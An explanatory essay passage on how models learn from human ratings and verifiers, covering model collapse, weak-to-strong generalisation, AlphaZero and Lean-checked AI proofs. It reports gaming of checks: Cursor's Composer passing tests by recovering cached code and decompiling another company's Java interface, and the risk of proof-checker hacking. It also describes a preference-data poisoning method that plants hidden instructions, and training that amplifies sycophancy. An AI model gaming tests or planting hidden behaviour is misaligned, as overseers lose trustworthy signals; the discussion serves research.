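An attacker who can choose which comparisons enter a dataset may not need false ones. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects existing comparisons by how well they fit a hidden instruction. Models trained on the selected comparisons with DPO begin to follow the instruction. The comparisons appear unrelated to it, so someone checking them one at a time would probably miss the effect. Unlike the original form of subliminal learning, this effect carries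 over to different models.

A company can limit how much each account contributes and compare suspicious ratings with those of trusted annotators. But an honest minority may also disagree with the annotators, so discarding unusual ratings could remove those of the learners in the oven example. Asking randomly chosen users for ratings is a better defence in this respect, because an attacker can press a feedback button at any time but can't decide whom the company asks. The company still needs to test the trained model, since manipulation may show up only in its behaviour.

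### Training on the output of earlier models

Each version of a model helps produce the data for the next. Chat logs contain its answers, users react only to the responses it gives, and some of its text ends up on the web. Training on the output of earlier models can make a model worse, which researchers call model collapse.

Suppose 1% of the answers in a dataset take an unusual but valid approach. If a model that has learned these proportions perfectly writes 100 new answers, there is a 37% chance that none of them takes that approach. If none does, and the next model learns only from those answers, it may never use the approach, and later models can't recover it from their predecessors' output.

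In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories, with each model writing a new set of stories for the next one. When the new stories replaced the old ones, prediction errors on the original kind of story rose with each generation, and the text eventually became incoherent. When the researchers kept the original stories and added the new ones, errors stayed level or fell.

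They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. If each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds about the same amount of error, so ten generations add ten times as much as one. If the data accumulates, generation i adds error in proportion to 1/i², because its new data is a shrinking share of the total. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.65, so the total error stays within about 1.65 times the first generation's, however many generations follow.

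Keeping the original data doesn't prevent every kind of decline. In the same study, models that generated pictures of faces still got slowly worse and lost details such as glasses. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. These findings are compatible because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors keep growing when synthetic data is added to real data, while *Strong Model Collapse* compared a mixture with an equal amount of purely real data.

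Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the research. They consider a catastrophic decline unlikely because companies don't delete their old data after training each model. They worry more about the loss of rare material, which could hurt smaller groups of users even if average performance held up.

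Training on user feedback differs from these experiments because people's reactions add new information in every round. But reinforcement learning works best with responses from the current model, while protecting against collapse depends on keeping older data. A company can do both, as OpenAI did when it mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.

Old data can preserve variety, but it won't correct a bias that is present in every round of feedback. In the muscle example, three rounds at η = 1 would raise agreement with the mistake from 30% to 66% if each round started from the previous model and the raters' preference stayed the same. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) observed a similar build-up with a judge model that had a favourite animal. The judge chose between lists of numbers that a neutral student had written,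 and training on those choices shifted the student's own preference among animals. In some cases the shift grew when the same judge rated the trained student's output in a second round.

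## Can a model become better than the people who judge it?

A model can become more accurate than any one of its raters because averaging their judgments removes the mistakes they don't share, though the model still copies the ones they do. People can also recognise good answers that they couldn't have written. In some fields, a program can check results that nobody could check by hand.

### Averaging many raters

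Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, about 61 of them will be right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published this argument in 1785.

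If all 101 people make the same errors, every vote is unanimous and the majority is right only 60% of the time. Most groups fall in between. The middle column below assumes that each person is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions but only 20% of the time on the rest, because of a common misconception, which still averages 60%.

| Number of raters | Independent errors | One question in five is misleading | Identical errors |
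|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | 60% |
| 1,001 | nearly 100% | 80% | 60% |

The middle group's majority never gets more than 80% of the questions right, no matter how many people join, because it answers nearly all the ordinary questions correctly and nearly all the misleading ones incorrectly.

Training on ratings has much the same effect. If raters choose the right answer 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward advantage of 0.41, and training at η = 10 multiplies its odds by about 58. A model that started at even odds would then be right 98% of the time, although no rater was right more than 60% of the time. On a misleading question, where most raters choose the wrong answer, the same training divides the odds of the right answer by about a million. The same amplification turned a mild preference for agreement into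 a strong tendency to agree.

Companies rarely collect 101 ratings of one answer, so a reward model has to average ratings across similar prompts. That should work for general qualities such as clarity, but it works much less well for isolated facts, because ratings of other answers provide little information about where an obscure poet was born.

### Recognising an answer one couldn't write

The logic problem 3-SAT shows how much easier it can be to judge a solution than to find one. The solver gets a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and must make each letter true or false so that every condition is met. With 50 letters there are about a million billion combinations, but anyone can check a proposed solution by going through the list once.

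Less formal tasks can have the same gap. Many people can pick the funnier of two jokes without being able to write either. A model trained on their choices could become funnier than they are, if some of its attempts are good enough for them to pick out. The model's skill is then limited by people's ability to judge jokes rather than write them.

Judging is no easier than doing when both require the same skill. Someone who can't follow a long argument can't reliably find the error in it. The evaluators who had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage accepted most of one trained model's wrong answers.

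### Strong students and weak teachers

A capable model may also be more accurate than the labels it learns from. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model to stand in for people who supervise an AI more capable than they are. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and fine-tuned a larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do.

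They reported the share of the gap that the student recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. Across 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. An extra training term, which encouraged the student to keep its confident answers when they differed from the teacher's, raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80%.

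The student could do this because pretraining had already taught it much of what the tasks required. It needed the labels mainly to identify the task, and some of the labels' errors cancelled out. The student did worst on the task closest to learning from users, which was to predict which chatbot response people would prefer, as a reward model does. On that task, it usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

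These experiments used fine-tuning on labels rather than reinforcement learning, and their models are now several generations old. The researchers also warned that a model may copy people's mistakes more easily than a small model's, because pretraining text contains many human mistakes.

Later theory helps explain when a student can escape its teacher's errors. With squared error, the argument is geometric. Let E(a, b) be the average squared difference between two sets of answers, and let w be the teacher's answers, s the student's and f the correct ones. If the student is the closest possible fit to the teacher, if it could represent the correct answers, and if any blend of two possible students is also a possible student, then

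E(s, f) ≤ E(w, f) − E(w, s)

The student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to models that output probabilities. It also finds that the main limits are the teacher's quality and the training objective, and advises against training the student so long that it fits the teacher's mistakes.

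The condition about fit matters because a student flexible enough to reproduce every label never disagrees with its teacher, so the guaranteed gain is zero. Scattered errors are hard to reproduce without memorising them, but a capable model can easily learn a simple rule such as "people prefer answers that agree with them". Weak-to-strong generalisation therefore seems least likely to help with the biases that averaging also leaves in place.

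### How AlphaZero learned without a human judge

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games or ratings. DeepMind gave it the rules and had it play against itself, starting with random moves.

Its neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability p(a) for each move a, along with a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, a search program uses those outputs to explore several hundred possible continuations. The search then gives its own probability, q(a), to each move, based on how often it explored that move. At the end of the game, the rules determine the actual result, z. Training adjusts the network to reduce

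(z − v)² − Σ q(a) · log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term improves the prediction of who will win. The second makes the network's move probabilities more like those of the search.

The search lets the network improve without a better player to copy. Suppose the network gives a winning sacrifice a probability of 2%. By looking several moves ahead, the search may find that the sacrifice works and raise its probability to 60%. Training then moves the network's probability towards 60%, so the next search starts from better suggestions. After about four hours of training on thousands of Google's chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a chess program already much stronger than any person. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

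Self-play also gives the model an opponent of about its own strength, so each result is uncertain and therefore informative. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent the model from learning this way, because good moves follow from the rules.

Training could start from random moves because even two players moving at random eventually finish a game. But random text would almost never contain a valid proof or a working program, so a language model needs pretraining before a verifier has anything to reward. The pass@k experiments show the same dependence on the starting model.

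### Proofs that no person had found

Many rewards for mathematics depend on comparing the model's answer with a known one, but a proof checker can test a proof without another to compare it with. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, someone writes a precise statement, the model writes a proof, and the checker tests whether each step follows from fixed rules. Developers can therefore reward a model for proving something that nobody has proved before.

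In October 2026 an AI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an important conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n (the letters in the earlier example). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives the refutation, an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input, and the result has a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI announced its own model's refutation in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* on 26 October.

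A month later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes* that no human has read it through.

A person couldn't have rated such a proof by reading it, so people checked it by computer. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did so within a day. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of those checkers come with proofs, relative to set theory, that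 they can't accept a false proof.

These precautions guard against the mathematical version of reward hacking. A model could satisfy a checker by proving an easier statement with a similar name, or by exploiting a bug in the software. The community therefore ran the final checks on an inert copy of the proof, where malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them. People still had to judge whether a short statement and the checking tools were right, but they didn't have to review 17 million lines.

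The model's share of the credit for the Riemann proof is disputed. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI couldn't have found the proof alone, because Alpöge guided the work over several months. McBurnett quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The 3-SAT algorithm is better evidence of what a model can do alone. Either way, models now produce correct mathematics that goes beyond what human judges had found or could readily check by reading.

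Lean checks only that a proof is valid, but mathematicians also want to understand it. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". OpenAI calls its October manuscripts a form of raw research data, and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Humans still judge whether a proof is illuminating, even though mathematics has the best verifiers of any field.

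### What the laboratories disclose

These results don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Anthropic's statement on the origin of the 3-SAT algorithm gives the date, the number of tokens and the human role, but not how the company trained the model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied a large release of results on 6 October 2026, doesn't mention reinforcement learning either, though it gives more detail about the attempts. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, and OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups.

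That leaves several explanations. Rewards from verifiers may have taught the model to reason better, or the success may come from a larger starting model. Long searches could also account for some of it, since a system can try many proofs and keep one that passes without any change to its weights. But the checker doesn't always guide the search. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion, in September 2026. Putting the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, by the company's account in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

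User data may also have contributed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the same problem with Alpöge and putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In an account quoted by Willison, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions. OpenAI replied that the model hadn't looked up user data, but didn't answer his second question, which was about training. According to Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026), OpenAI at first couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. There is no evidence that their private work trained the model that found the proof, but a proof checker can't rule this out, because it establishes only that a proof is correct.

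### Making harder tasks for Composer 2.5

Once a model passes nearly every task, it learns little more from a verifier. If it succeeds 95% of the time and training compares eight attempts at each task, all eight will be correct in about two-thirds of the groups, and those groups have no effect in GRPO. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than one group in a hundred has no effect. Games avoid this problem because the opponent gets stronger as the player improves, but most other tasks don't get harder on their own.

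During reinforcement learning, Cursor's coding agent began to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected harder tasks and created new ones as it trained Composer 2.5. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

In feature deletion, an agent removes part of a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests supply the reward. Because breaking a program is easier than repairing it, the agent can create a difficult task even if it couldn't do the task itself. The task must have a solution, because the original code was one.

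Composer could pass the tests with solutions Cursor didn't want. Besides recovering a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache, it once found compiled Java code and decompiled it to reconstruct another company's programming interface. A more skilled model could find more ways to pass the same tests, and Cursor reports that the workarounds grew more sophisticated as Composer improved.

Feature deletion also has a limit that proof checking doesn't. The model has to rebuild a feature that a programmer has already written, and the tests check only what their author thought to test. A model could learn to do this faster and more reliably than people, but passing the tests wouldn't show that its code was better designed than theirs.

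### The argument for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, want to extend this approach far beyond games and proofs. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that developers have used up much of the best human text, and that copying what people know can't by itself produce discoveries that people haven't made. It concludes that future systems should learn mainly from what happens when they act.

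Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, in which a person rates an action before seeing its consequences. For example, an annotator might rate an answer about oven temperatures before anyone has used it to bake a cake. They propose grounded rewards, which depend on what actually happens, such as whether the cake burns. For a health assistant, the signals might include resting heart rate and hours of sleep. A user could still set the goal, and the system would learn which combination of signals to pursue and adjust it when the user was unhappy. They also want systems to learn over months or years instead of treating each conversation separately.

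Jin and colleagues count conversations with users as part of this experience. They also expect people to give more written feedback once they know models learn from it. But a chat usually records what the user thought of an answer, often before acting on it. Much of this feedback is therefore still prejudgement by Silver and Sutton's standard.

The mathematical results support the case for grounded rewards where the reward is exact. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the journalist Kai Williams (2026) says this ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that models solve the hardest problems in those fields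 but struggle to plan a wedding.

One serious difficulty is that most measurements of the world are imperfect proxies too. A low resting heart rate usually goes with fitness, but some drugs also lower it. Chess avoids this problem because winning is itself the goal. Silver and Sutton propose letting the user's reactions correct the choice of signals. This could work when users can see that something has gone wrong, but otherwise it brings back the blind spots of human judges that grounded rewards were meant to avoid. A system that learns from someone over several years would also have many chances to influence that person's reactions.

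Experience is also slow and sometimes dangerous to collect. AlphaZero played tens of millions of chess games against itself, and its losses harmed nobody. An assistant that learned to give medical advice by trial and error would hurt people in the process. Simulations are safer, but a model trained in one can learn to exploit its flaws, as Composer did.

These objections don't refute the central claim. A model can learn from results something that no rater knew. The argument looks strong in fields where tests are fast, accurate and harmless. It is weakest where results arrive late or people disagree about what counts as a good result.

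### Advice that no program can check

Suppose someone in an unhappy job asks a chatbot whether to resign now or find another job first. Asking them right away whether they liked the answer is quick, but it rewards the model for reassuring them. The ratings given after a purchase in the simulated shop suggest that asking five years later would be better. Even then, a person who resigned and is happy doesn't know how things would have gone if they had stayed until they found another job.

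A company could get round this by giving people different advice at random and comparing the groups. Suppose the better advice raises life satisfaction after five years by a tenth of a standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of d standard deviations takes about 16/d² people in each group, which here is 1,600. The company would have to randomize the career advice it gave to 3,200 people and then wait five years for a result, whereas Lean can check a proof the same day. The result would also be an average that might not apply to the next person who asked, and the job market might have changed by then.

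The other routes to improvement help somewhat. A model can combine the judgements of thousands of people who have given or received career advice, so it avoids the quirks of any one friend. It may also suggest an option that the user hadn't thought of but recognises as sensible, such as asking for a transfer. But averaging won't remove a preference for comforting answers if most people share it, and users can't be relied on to recognise the best advice when it is unwelcome.

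It is also harder to say what "better than the judges" means here, because whether a job is good depends partly on whether the person doing it values it, while a proof's validity doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Self-reported satisfaction is a natural measure, but a chatbot could raise it by persuading people to expect less. Some people would call that wisdom and others manipulation, and measuring satisfaction couldn't settle the disagreement.

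Some parts of the question have answers that a program can check later. Employment records could show how long people with similar experience took to find work after resigning, and how much they then earned. A model trained to predict those outcomes could become more accurate than a careers adviser, since each prediction eventually turns out right or wrong. But the model couldn't learn from those records whether leaving a job that this particular user hates is worth six months without pay.
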